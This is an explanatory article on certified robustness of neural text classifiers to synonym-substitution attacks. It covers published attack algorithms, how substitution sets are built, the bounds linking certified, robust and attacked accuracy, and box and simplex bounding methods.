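# Certified robustness of text classifiers to synonym substitution

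## Text classifiers, synonym attacks and the idea of a certificate

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and replacing a few words with near-synonyms can change their output even when a human reader would see no difference in meaning. Certified robustness to synonym substitution is a guarantee, for one text at a time, that this cannot happen. Given a list of allowed substitutes for each word, a certification method tries to prove that no combination of them changes the predicted class. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) brought the idea to neural networks for text.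 The main technique in both papers came from work on images.

Jia and colleagues describe a film review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", which an ordinarily trained network correctly classified as negative. The attacker only had to replace "found" with "discovered" for the same network to classify the review as positive. But in another review the attacker had to change fifteen words, including turning "looked very cheesy" into "seemed supremely dorky".

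### From words to class scores

A neural network computes with numbers, so its first step is to look each word up in a table. The entry for a word w is its word embedding φ(w), a vector that is usually a few hundred numbers long. Jia and colleagues start from GloVe vectors, a public table with 300 numbers per word, in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. A text of n words becomes a list of n vectors. The network combines the list into a single vector of fixed length, and a last layer turns that vector into one score per class, called a logit. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. (The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum, which preserves their order.) Swapping a word replaces one vector in the list, so the main task in certification is to work out how far such replacements can move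 the logits.

Architectures differ mainly in how they combine the vectors. The simplest, the bag-of-words model, averages or sums them, which discards word order, and passes the result through a small feedforward network (a few layers of weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function after each). In *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) point out that bag-of-words classifiers do well on long documents, where a few strong words like "awesome" are enough to classify the text, but handle negation badly.

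A convolutional network (CNN) keeps some local order. In the version that Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, made standard, a filter is a weight vector w that slides along the text and produces one number for each window of h neighbouring words:

cᵢ = f(w · [φ(xᵢ), …, φ(xᵢ₊ₕ₋₁)] + b)

Here b is a constant and f a nonlinear function. Max-over-time pooling keeps the largest of these numbers, so each filter contributes one feature however long the text is. Kim used windows of three, four and five words with 100 filters for each, giving 300 features. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has a smaller example, in which eleven words, each represented by six numbers, pass through nine filters. Pooling leaves nine numbers, and a last layer turns those into two class scores. The CNN of Jia and colleagues averages over positions instead of taking the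 maximum.

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the words in order and carries a state vector from each word to the next, so a swap at the first word can affect every later step. At each step it computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply parts of the state to control how much old information stays and how much new information enters.

Attention lets one word's vector depend directly on words at any distance. The network scores the word against each of the others, usually by a dot product, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the other words' vectors. The decomposable attention model, which Jia and colleagues also certify, applies attention between two sentences. A transformer stacks many layers in which every word attends to every word in the text, with a small feedforward network after each attention step. BERT and nearly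 all later language models use this design. Swapping one word changes every word's vector after a single such layer. Neither of the 2019 papers certified a transformer, and Huang and colleagues expected their bounds to loosen as networks get deeper.

### Three datasets

Most experiments in this field use the same few text datasets. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, known as IMDB, has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all strongly positive or strongly negative. The reviews average 229 words. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has 11,855 single sentences from film reviews. Socher and colleagues had three people rate each of the 215,154 phrases in these sentences, then merged the ratings into five classes. Robustness papers often use the two-class version, which leaves out the neutral sentences and, by Kim's count, has 9,613 sentences averaging 19 words.

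The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) poses a different task. Given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, the classifier must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015) collected 570,152 pairs by showing crowd workers a photo caption and asking them to write one caption that is definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", a worker might write "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis. Four more people labelled about a tenth of the pairs. All five labels agreed on only 58% of these, so SNLI labels are less clear-cut than the sentiment of an angry review. Attacks on SNLI usually alter only the hypothesis, which has about eight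 words.

Text length matters a good deal in what follows, because the number of possible rewordings grows exponentially with it.

### Searching for a harmful combination

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues introduced the standard synonym attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). The attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker can submit texts and see the class probabilities but knows nothing about the network's internals. It uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate texts and breeds better ones from them.

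The algorithm's basic step is to replace one word. It picks the word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms and skipping articles and prepositions. It collects up to eight close neighbours from a table of word vectors in which synonyms lie near each other, then uses a language model (a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is) to keep the four that fit the context best. It tries each of these on the classifier under attack and keeps the one that most raises the probability of the class the attacker wants.

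The attack creates its first generation by applying this move to the original text 60 separate times. If the candidate with the highest target probability flips the prediction, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise, that candidate passes unchanged into the next generation, along with 59 children. To make each child, the attack draws two parents with probability proportional to their scores, takes the word at each position from one of them at random, and then makes one more swap. The search stops after 20 generations, and it counts as a failure if it has to change more than 20% of the words in a review or 25% of those in an SNLI hypothesis.

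Against an LSTM on IMDB, the attack flipped the classifier's prediction on 97% of 1,000 correctly classified reviews, changing 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the basic move greedily, without a population, flipped 52%. Much of the damage therefore comes from finding combinations of swaps, which is a reason to doubt any defence that considers one swap at a time. On SNLI, where the texts are shorter, the success rate was 70%. In one example, replacing "runner" with "racer" in the hypothesis changed the prediction from entailment to contradiction. Twenty volunteers read 100 altered IMDB reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment, so most of the flips look like real classifier errors. However, the study had no comparison with unaltered reviews, which readers also sometimes misjudge.

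Alzantot and colleagues then tried to make the network more robust by adding 1,000 successful attacks to the training data and retraining from scratch. The new network classified those 1,000 texts almost perfectly but was no more robust on the test set. This was a preliminary experiment, and larger versions do help somewhat, but they also train on only a sample of the possible attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts defences into adversarial training of this kind, methods that detect or control the perturbation, and certification. Of these, only certification aims at a statement about every attack of a given type.

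### The perturbation set and what a certificate proves

A statement about every attack needs an exact description of what the attacker may do, called the threat model. Let x = x₁ x₂ … xₙ be a text. For each position i, the substitution set S(x, i) contains the words that may stand there, the original word xᵢ included. How researchers choose these words is a subject of its own. The perturbation set contains every text that takes one word from S(x, i) at every position:

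B(x) = { x̃ : x̃ᵢ ∈ S(x, i) for every i }

Suppose the text is "made the best films", with "delivered" allowed for "made", "better" for "best" and "movies" for "films". The sets have sizes 2, 1, 2 and 2, so B(x) has 2 · 1 · 2 · 2 = 8 members. Some threat models add a substitution budget δ, the largest number of words the attacker may replace. With δ = 1, four of the eight texts remain.

S(x, i) must depend only on the original text. The genetic attack, as first published, looked up neighbours of the altered text at each step. Repeated substitutions could therefore replace a word with one far from the original, and one swap could allow or prevent another. No simple formula describes the texts this process can reach, so Jia and colleagues fixed the sets in advance and restricted the attack to them.

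Now let z(c, x) be the logit of class c on text x, and let y be the correct class. The margin of a text x̃ is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, and the worst-case margin M(x) is the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set:

M(x) = min over x̃ ∈ B(x) of [ z(y, x̃) − max over c ≠ y of z(c, x̃) ]

If M(x) is positive, the classifier is right on every text in B(x). Computing M(x) exactly is usually infeasible, but we can show that it is positive by proving that L ≤ M(x) for some positive number L.

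If we replace y with the predicted class, the same argument gives a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction never changes, whether or not it is correct. Even a useless classifier that outputs "positive" for all texts has a certificate for every one of them. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts an example only if the certified prediction is correct.

### Why nobody can simply check every text

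The perturbation set is finite, so in principle a computer could run the classifier on every text in it. But with the substitution sets of Jia and colleagues, IMDB reviews have a median of 10^31 variants and a maximum of 10^271. At a billion texts per second, checking the median review would take about 300 trillion years. Even short synonym lists can produce numbers this large, since 103 words with one substitute each give 2^103, or about 10^31, combinations.

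Every variant of a short text can be checked when only a few words may be swapped. On SST, Huang and colleagues found at most 49 variants of a sentence with one swap, 674 with up to two and 5,136 with up to three. They checked all of these, but an exhaustive check was infeasible by six swaps. When they allowed keyboard typos instead of synonyms, three changes already gave up to 1,436,026 variants. Exhaustive checks of small cases are valuable because they give the true answer, which can be used to judge both attacks and proofs.

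### Bracketing the robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples x for which the classifier labels every text in B(x) correctly. When it can't be computed, two measurable quantities give an upper and a lower bound on it.

Take one test example and suppose that a valid proof shows the classifier to be correct on all of B(x). Then it is correct on all of B(x), and the example counts towards robust accuracy. Next suppose that the classifier is correct on all of B(x). An attack that searches only inside B(x) cannot find an error there, so the example survives the attack. Each group of examples contains the one before it, and counting them over the same test set gives

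certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Since x belongs to B(x), accuracy under attack is no higher than clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered text, as long as examples the classifier already gets wrong count as errors under attack. The right-hand inequality fails if the attack may leave B(x), as the original genetic attack may. The interval between the bounds can be narrow, or too wide to be very informative. Jia and colleagues trained two CNNs on IMDB in different ways, and the interval ran from 74.2% to 75.0% for one and from 0.3% to 35.2% for the other.

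A wide bracket doesn't show which end is inaccurate, and the upper end, set by attacks, can be badly wrong. A failed attack shows only that one search, using particular heuristics and limited effort, found no error. Huang and colleagues compared HotFlip, an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose its swaps, with an exhaustive check on SST. HotFlip found no way to flip the prediction for a positive sentence about a romp "that hollywood too rarely provides", but the exhaustive check found that replacing "provides" with "gives" was enough. The overall effect of such misses depends on the size of the perturbation set. For a network trained against HotFlip, accuracy with up to three synonym swaps was 76.8% under the attack and 74.6% under the exhaustive check. With up to three typos, the figures were 74.9% and 25.8%.

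The lower end depends on whether the proof method is sound and whether it is complete. A sound method certifies only robust inputs, which is required for the left-hand inequality to hold. A complete method also certifies every robust input. Suppose the worst-case margin of a review is 0.4, so the review is robust. A sound method may compute a lower limit of 0.1 and issue a certificate, or compute a lower limit of −0.3 and issue none. If the worst-case margin were −0.2, no sound method could compute a positive lower limit. A missing certificate from an incomplete method therefore does not show that a successful attack exists.

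Exhaustive checking and exact solvers are both sound and complete. Exact solvers translate the network into a system of constraints and search for a violation, but Huang and colleagues describe them as computationally demanding and hard to scale. The practical methods give up completeness. They replace B(x) with a larger, simpler region that contains the embeddings of all the allowed texts, along with many points that correspond to no text, and bound the logits over the whole region. How loose these bounds are depends on how far apart the vectors of the allowed substitutes lie, which depends first on which words the substitution sets contain.

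## How the sets of allowed substitutes are built

An obvious way to find substitutes for a word is to take its nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors, but with ordinary vectors these can include its opposites. Training places two words close together when they occur in similar contexts, as opposites do. For example, people write about expensive and inexpensive restaurants in much the same way. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) lists "cheaper" and "inexpensive" among the five nearest GloVe neighbours of "expensive", and "west" as the nearest neighbour of "east". If these substitutes were allowed, an attacker could reverse the meaning of a review, and a classifier would be right to change its answer.

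### Counter-fitting

Mrkšić and colleagues were working on dialogue systems, where a program that takes "cheaper" and "pricey" for synonyms will misunderstand what the user wants. Their method, counter-fitting, starts from finished word vectors and moves them to agree with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two vectors by their angle, d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w). This is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Writing u′ for the new version of a vector u, the method minimises the sum of three costs:

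- Antonym repel: the sum of max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′)) over all listed antonym pairs.
- Synonym attract: the sum of d(u′, w′) over all listed synonym pairs.
- Vector space preservation: the sum of max(0, d(u′, w′) − d(u, w)) over all pairs that started within a distance of 0.2 of each other.

The antonym loss is zero once the vectors of two antonyms are at right angles, so the method does not push them further apart. The synonym loss is zero only when the vectors of two synonyms point in exactly the same direction. Both losses apply only to listed words. The preservation loss also affects unlisted words because it increases when words that began as neighbours move apart, so a listed word that moves tends to pull its unlisted neighbours with it.

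The synonym pairs came from the Paraphrase Database (PPDB), a large collection of paraphrases that labels each pair with a relation such as equivalence or exclusion. The antonym pairs came from PPDB and from WordNet, a lexicon with hand-made synonym and antonym pairs. The two sources gave 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. A full run took less than two minutes on a laptop.

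After counter-fitting, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity, the rank correlation between the GloVe distances and the human ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.58. For Paragram, a set of vectors already trained on PPDB, it rose from 0.69 to 0.74. An average human rater reaches 0.78. Counter-fitting repaired eight of the 17 worst errors that Mrkšić and colleagues list for Paragram. Five of the repaired pairs were on none of the lists, which suggests that counter-fitting also affects words indirectly, through their neighbours. But "bride" and "groom" were still too similar, as were "dinner" and "breakfast".

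### Eight neighbours and a language model

The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues looks for substitutes in a table of counter-fitted word vectors. It takes a word's eight nearest neighbours and discards any at a Euclidean distance above 0.5, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.875 if the vectors have length 1. The classifier under attack has its own word vectors, so two words that are close together in the attacker's table can be far apart in the classifier.

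The language model then keeps the four candidates that fit best, even when all eight fit badly. Whether a word is included therefore depends on the other candidates.

Two experiments that cite this recipe may still have allowed different words. Alzantot and colleagues describe their table as counter-fitted GloVe, but the file of counter-fitted vectors that Mrkšić published online is based on Paragram. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that reimplements published attacks, also uses counter-fitted Paragram vectors in its version of the genetic attack. It sets the distance limit to 0.5 as well, but the parameter's name, max_mse_dist, suggests that the distance is squared, which would make the limit looser.

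### Turning the recipe into a fixed set

Since S(x, i) must depend only on the original text, Jia and colleagues had to change this recipe before they could prove anything about it. They kept the eight neighbours within the distance limit. Call this list, with w itself included, N(w). Their substitution set is then

S(x, i) = { w ∈ N(xᵢ) : log P(window with w) ≥ log P(window with xᵢ) − 5 }

The window consists of the word at position i and the six words on each side of it, and P is the probability that a language model assigns to the window. If the logarithm is natural, the threshold of 5 allows substitutes that make the window up to about 150 times less probable.

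All the surrounding words in this formula come from the original text, and the attacker may replace each position only once. This makes the choices at different positions independent, so B(x) can contain every combination of them. The drawback is that the filter never tests two swaps together. In one of the altered reviews in the appendix of Jia and colleagues, "so many times" has become "too many time". The filter tests "too" only in front of the original "many times", and "time" only after the original "so many".

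Fixing the sets also saves computation. The genetic attack recomputes its language-model scores in every generation. With fixed sets, an average IMDB review of 229 words needs at most about 1,800 scores, eight per word, however long the attack searches. Jia and colleagues also switched to a faster language model, which let them use more context. The original attack's model was so slow that it scored each substitute using only one word on each side. That is often too little context to tell whether "past" is a preposition or a noun, for example. The slow model could have defined equally exact sets, but computing them with a useful amount of context would have taken too long.

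Jia and colleagues train the classifier against all of N(w) and apply the language model filter only at test time. They chose this because a classifier trained on filtered sets might specialise in the substitutions that this particular language model accepts. Since S(x, i) is a subset of N(xᵢ), the classifier is trained against a larger set than the one it faces in the test.

On SNLI, the attacker may change only the hypothesis, so S(x, i) = {xᵢ} for every word of the premise. Jia and colleagues took this restriction from the original attack and note that an attacker could also change the premise. With eight substitutes at every position, an eight-word hypothesis has at most 9^8, or about 43 million, variants, far fewer than for IMDB.

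### Lexicons instead of vectors

Huang and colleagues take their substitutes directly from PPDB, without using the vector table. To keep sentences grammatical, they run a part-of-speech tagger and keep only pairs whose fine-grained tags match, so a plural noun can replace another plural noun but not a verb. The filter takes little compute and is easy to reproduce, but it checks only word class. In one of their examples, a film that "fails loudly" becomes one that "fails aloud", which passes the filter because both words are adverbs.

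The synonym attacks that researchers use to test defences draw on other lexicons. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet. It decides which words to replace first by combining how strongly the prediction depends on each word with how much the word's best available substitute lowers the probability of the correct class. The original attack also swaps named entities, such as the names of people and places, but TextAttack's version does not. WordNet synonyms are a separate source of substitutes from the counter-fitted neighbours, because counter-fitting used WordNet only for antonyms.

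*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), which uses particle swarm optimisation (*PSO*) as its search method, takes its substitutes from HowNet. This database describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, which are meant to be the smallest units of meaning. Words with matching sememes are candidates for a swap. HowNet annotates each sense of a word separately, whereas a word vector mixes all the senses together. The effect of mixing can be seen in the altered reviews of Jia and colleagues, where "the worst writing" becomes "the toughest writing", a swap that works in some sentences but hardly in this one.

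An attack that takes its substitutes from WordNet or HowNet can use words that are not in a perturbation set built from word vectors. Success with such words does not disprove a certificate for that set.

Later certification papers mostly returned to vectors. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) allows any substitute whose GloVe vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to that of the original word, after the vectors are corrected by counter-fitting and "all-but-the-top". It sets no limit on the number of synonyms and ignores context, so the same synonym table applies to every text. The method also draws random rewordings from a second, larger list for each word, but the attacker is limited to the synonym table.

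Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, take eight neighbours within a distance of 0.5 "in the GloVe embedding space", and cite Jia and colleagues for the setting. Jia and colleagues used counter-fitted vectors, so the phrase is probably shorthand, but anyone who took it literally would build different sets. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also define synonyms as the k nearest words within a Euclidean distance, and neither paper includes a language model in its definition. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying large language models, starts from WordNet and adds embedding neighbours and domain-specific lexicons.

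### One sentence, different sets

This small example uses real neighbour lists printed by Mrkšić and colleagues. The lists give at most five neighbours per word and no distances, so the example uses no more than five and ignores the limit of 0.5. The sentence is "British hotels are expensive", and "hotels" and "are" are assumed to have no substitutes. One recipe uses the neighbours in plain GloVe. The other uses the counter-fitted neighbours and removes words of a different word class, as Huang and colleagues do with PPDB, though here by hand. The middle row shows the counter-fitted neighbours before this filter.

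| Recipe | Substitutes for "British" | Substitutes for "expensive" | Texts in B(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GloVe | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | 6 · 6 = 36 |
| Counter-fitted | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford | 6 · 6 = 36 |
| Counter-fitted, same word class | none | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey | 1 · 5 = 5 |

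For the sentence "British hotels are expensive", the plain GloVe set allows "American hotels are inexpensive", so a classifier certified on this set must give both sentences the same label despite the change in nationality and price. Counter-fitting removes the opposites but still allows "BBC hotels are afford". The word-class filter removes the ungrammatical substitutes, which in this case leaves "British" with none. Counter-fitting is still needed because the filter alone would keep "inexpensive", which is an adjective like "expensive".

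Filtering with a language model would give yet another set. It would probably exclude "afford" and keep "London hotels" and "UK hotels", which are fluent. The two filters therefore differ in what they exclude as well as in how strict they are, and neither directly tests whether the new sentence keeps the original meaning.

### Budgets

The size of B(x) depends heavily on the substitution budget δ. If position i has mᵢ substitutes other than the original word, B(x) contains 1 + Σ mᵢ texts when δ = 1. Raising δ to 2 adds mᵢmⱼ texts for every pair of positions. Without a budget, the number of texts is the product of all the (1 + mᵢ). For a text of 100 words with four substitutes each, B(x) contains 401 texts when δ = 1, about 10.4 million when δ = 3, and about 8 · 10^69 without a budget.

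Huang and colleagues train with a limit of three replaced words and test with limits from one to six. Jia and colleagues set no limit. Ye and colleagues include one in their theory but let the attacker replace every word in their experiments. The genetic attack can change up to 20% of a text's words, which still permits 45 changes in an average review. *CluCERT* instead computes, for each text, the largest number of replaced words that the certificate covers.

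If the substitution sets are the same, a certificate without a budget is stronger than one with a budget of δ words, because it covers texts with any number of substitutions. A certificate for three swaps does not guarantee robustness to four. A budget can be the more realistic assumption, however, because a reader would probably notice if an attacker replaced every second word of a review.

| Work | Source of substitutes | Substitutes per word | Use of context | Budget |
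|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | Counter-fitted vectors, distance up to 0.5 | Best 4 of up to 8 | Language model ranks candidates in the current text | 20% of words on IMDB, 25% on SNLI |
| Jia and colleagues | Counter-fitted vectors, with a distance limit | Up to 8 | Language model with a threshold, on the original text, at test time only | None |
| Huang and colleagues | PPDB | No stated limit | Part of speech | 3 words in training, 1 to 6 in tests |
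| Ren and colleagues, in the version of TextAttack | WordNet | No stated limit | None | None |
| Ye and colleagues | Counter-fitted GloVe, cosine at least 0.8 | No limit | None | None in the experiments |
| Bouri and Saoud | GloVe, distance up to 0.5 | Up to 8 | None | None |

Certified accuracies from different rows of this table are not comparable, because they measure robustness to different sets of substitutes. Jia and colleagues report 74.2% for their CNN on IMDB. When Ye and colleagues ran the same method with their own synonym table, they got 79.74%. Some of the gap may come from other differences between the experiments, such as the choice of test reviews.

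### Neighbours of neighbours

Nearest-neighbour lists can allow one word to replace another but not the reverse, whereas synonymy in everyday use goes both ways, as with "film" and "movie". For example, if three words a, b and c lie on a line at 0, 0.3 and 0.5, and each may be replaced only by its nearest neighbour, then b may replace a, but a may not replace b, because b is closer to c. The same thing happens with a limit of eight neighbours when a word lies on the edge of a crowded region and its neighbours each have eight words closer to them.

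A pure distance threshold, like the one in Ye and colleagues, avoids this asymmetry, since the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. Their proof assumes symmetry, so they couldn't simply have reused a list with a limit of eight. A language-model filter can bring the asymmetry back even when the lists are symmetric. Suppose the window around a common word has a log probability of −40, which falls to −47 with a rare synonym in its place. Replacing the common word with the rare one lowers the log probability by 7, which is above the threshold of 5, so the filter rejects the swap. The opposite swap makes the text more probable, so it passes.

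Asymmetry matters when a classifier certifies incoming text. If an attacker changes x into x̃ and submits x̃, the classifier can compute a certificate only for x̃, and that certificate covers B(x̃). If the swaps don't work in reverse, the original x may lie outside B(x̃), and then the certificate doesn't show whether the attacker's changes affected the prediction.

Allowed substitution is not transitive, even when a distance limit is the only rule. With a limit of 0.5, words at positions 0, 0.4 and 0.8 form two allowed pairs, but the outer words are too far apart to replace each other. Repeated swaps were such a problem in the original attack because each step is small and nothing limits the total distance. Jia and colleagues measured the reach of such chains by grouping all words that are linked through a series of neighbours. In their vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 were in a single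 group, which contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that used one vector per group would be robust to every swap, but it could hardly tell good reviews from bad ones.

Of the remaining 30,878 words, 24,389 had no neighbours. The attacker therefore has no substitutes for nearly half of the vocabulary, even with no limit on the number of words changed, and certified training rewards a classifier for relying on such words. Jia and colleagues noticed this problem for words missing from the counter-fitted table, which can never have substitutes, and deleted them from the IMDB reviews before classification. They kept the words that are in the table but have no neighbours.

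## Enclosing a set of word vectors in a convex hull, box or simplex

Practical certification methods replace the finite set of embedded texts with a continuous region that contains all of them. The region has infinitely many points, but if its shape is simple, it can be described with a few numbers. A computer can often use those numbers to find the smallest value of a function on the region without checking the points one by one.

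Let P be the set of embedded texts in B(x), R a region that contains P, and m(v) the margin when the network receives the vectors v. Taking a minimum over a larger set can only lower it, so

min over v ∈ R of m(v) ≤ min over v ∈ P of m(v) = M(x).

If the left-hand side is positive, then so is the worst-case margin M(x). The converse fails because the lowest margin in R may occur at a point that is not the embedding of any text. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues point out in *NLP Verification* (2024) that usually only a tiny fraction of the vectors in a verified region correspond to valid sentences.

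### The hull and the box

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. It consists of all weighted averages of the points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three points is a triangle unless they lie on a line.

For a linear score, replacing the points with their convex hull doesn't change the lowest score, because the score of a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. With a nonlinear score, even the hull can contain points that score lower than any of the original points. For example, the score |t| − 0.5 is 0.5 at both t = −1 and t = 1, but −0.5 at their midpoint, t = 0.

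If the number of substitutions is unlimited, the convex hull of all the embedded texts is the product of the hulls at each position, so a method can handle each position separately and still get the exact hull.

A list of its corners describes a hull completely, and for one word this list is short. However, many verification algorithms need the flat faces that bound the region, and in 300 dimensions there can be a huge number of these. Casadio and colleagues call it computationally infeasible to calculate convex hulls precisely enough in high dimensions. The usual replacement is a box, which has only a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate j of the vector at position i:

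ℓᵢⱼ = min over w ∈ S(x, i) of φ(w)ⱼ

uᵢⱼ = max over w ∈ S(x, i) of φ(w)ⱼ

This is the smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains all the word vectors. For 300-dimensional vectors, it takes 600 numbers per position. Since the box is convex and contains the points, it also contains their hull:

points ⊂ hull ⊂ box.

The box can be much larger than the hull. A box in 300 dimensions has up to 2^300 corners, whereas the hull of a substitution set used by Jia and colleagues has at most nine, because the set has at most nine words.

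### Three synonyms on a diagonal

Suppose a word and its two synonyms have the vectors (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the score for the correct class is x₁ − x₂ + 0.5. All three words score 0.5, so an attacker can't change the score by swapping them. The convex hull is the line segment from (0, 0) to (2, 2), and every point on it also scores 0.5.

The box is the square in which both coordinates run from 0 to 2. At its corner (0, 2), the score is 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the lower limit is negative and the certificate fails, even though no word has this vector. The two coordinates of each real word are equal, but the box keeps only the range of each coordinate, so it also includes points whose coordinates differ.

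There are two ways to repair this. One is to rotate the space by 45 degrees, so that the new coordinates are a = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and b = (x₂ − x₁)/√2. The words now lie at (0, 0), (√2, 0) and (2√2, 0), and the score becomes 0.5 − √2 · b. Since b is 0 for all three words, the box around them has no height, and the lower limit on the score is 0.5.

The other way is to apply the first linear layer to the points before taking the minimum and maximum. In this example, the layer's output is the score, which is 0.5 for each of the three words, so both bounds are 0.5.

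Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, analyse the general form of this problem, long known in numerical mathematics as the wrapping effect. They randomly rotate an n-dimensional cube and enclose it in a new box. The box is about √(2n/π) times as wide as the original cube, although the rotation does not stretch the cube. For n = 300 this factor is about 14, and the widening recurs at each later layer where a method computes new bounds.

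A rotation can make the box better or worse, so it has to suit the points. If the three synonyms had started on a horizontal line, turning them by 45 degrees would have created the problem. Casadio and colleagues embed each sentence as one vector, put a box around a sentence and its rewordings, and then rotate the box to fit them more closely. They found that regions built from rewordings were easier to verify than balls of fixed radius around each sentence, partly because of their size and partly because of their more precise shape.

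### A learned layer before the box

A text classifier needs boxes for thousands of words at once, and a separate rotation for each word would be awkward because the later layers expect all words in the same coordinates. Jia and colleagues instead let the network learn a single transformation for the whole vocabulary. They define the vector of a word as

φ(w) = ReLU(g(φᵖʳᵉ(w))),

where φᵖʳᵉ(w) is the fixed GloVe vector, g is a learned linear transformation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. They compute the box from the transformed vectors φ(w). Since they train the whole network to have good certified bounds, g has an incentive to arrange the vectors so that the hull of each substitution set nearly fills its box.

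Taking the limits after this layer is practical because the layer handles each word separately. For an average IMDB review, with up to nine vectors per word, it processes at most about 2,000 vectors. Once the network combines words, the number of possible inputs to each step multiplies, so the method has to switch to limits.

To see how much the layer matters, Jia and colleagues also trained CNNs on IMDB without it, using the GloVe vectors directly, and with the layer but with the box computed around the GloVe vectors first and its limits then passed through g. No CNN of either kind got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set (reviews held back from training for tuning). When the limits were taken after the layer, the CNN reached 72.5% on 1,000 development reviews. The second variant can compute exactly the same functions as the full model, so its lower result must come from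 the looser limits and their effect on training.

They also measured the width of the box for each word with neighbours. They divided the width in each coordinate by that coordinate's standard deviation across the vocabulary, so that a layer could not appear to help merely by shrinking every vector, and then averaged over all coordinates. After certified training, the boxes were narrower than the original GloVe boxes for 78.2% of words, compared with 54.5% after normal training. The layer might narrow the boxes by rotating the hulls into a better position or by suppressing the directions in which synonyms differ, but these measurements don't show which.

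### A simplex for a limited number of swaps

Huang and colleagues had a different reason to avoid the box. It treats each position independently, so it can't represent their limit of δ swaps and includes texts in which every word has changed. For a long sentence and δ = 3, nearly all of the box is unnecessary.

Their alternative joins the sentence's word vectors end to end into one long vector x₀. Let p₁, …, p_M be the vectors of all the sentences that differ from the original by exactly one swap. For δ = 1, the convex hull of x₀ and these M points is the tightest convex region that contains them all. It has at most M + 1 corners, and M is small for the short sentences of SST.

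For larger δ, the number of reworded sentences grows quickly, and Huang and colleagues considered the exact hull infeasible to work with. They stretch the small hull away from x₀ by a factor of δ instead. The new region is the hull of x₀ and the M vertices

v = x₀ + δ(p − x₀), one for each single-swap sentence p.

They call this region a simplex, which generalises a triangle to more dimensions. It still has at most M + 1 corners, whatever δ is.

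To show that the simplex contains every sentence with up to δ swaps, take a sentence x̃ with k swaps, where k ≤ δ. Let p₁, …, pₖ now be the k sentences that each make just one of these swaps. Since the swaps are at different positions, they change different parts of the long vector, and their effects add up:

x̃ − x₀ = (p₁ − x₀) + … + (pₖ − x₀)

Let v₁, …, vₖ be the corresponding vertices. Give each of them the weight 1/δ, and give x₀ the remaining weight 1 − k/δ. These weights are non-negative and add up to 1, so the weighted average lies in the simplex. It equals

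(1/δ)(v₁ + … + vₖ) + (1 − k/δ)x₀ = x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + … + (pₖ − x₀) = x̃.

For instance, suppose a two-word sentence represents each word by one number, with x₀ = (0, 0), and each word has a substitute with the value 1. With δ = 2, the vertices are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The sentence with both swaps is (1, 1), the midpoint of the last two. The vertices (2, 0) and (0, 2) don't correspond to any sentence, and the triangle has twice the area of the box from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

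The simplex also avoids the problem of the diagonal synonyms in the first layer. Huang and colleagues send all M + 1 vertices through the first layer and take the smallest and the largest value of each output:

lower limit of output i = min over all vertices v of h₁(v)ᵢ

upper limit of output i = max over all vertices v of h₁(v)ᵢ

Here h₁ is a linear layer followed by a non-decreasing activation function, such as ReLU. A linear function reaches its maximum and minimum over a convex hull at the corners, and a non-decreasing function preserves the order of values, so these limits hold for the entire simplex. The method does not compute the faces of the region. In the three-synonym example with δ = 1, this is the second repair, which gives a lower limit of 0.5.

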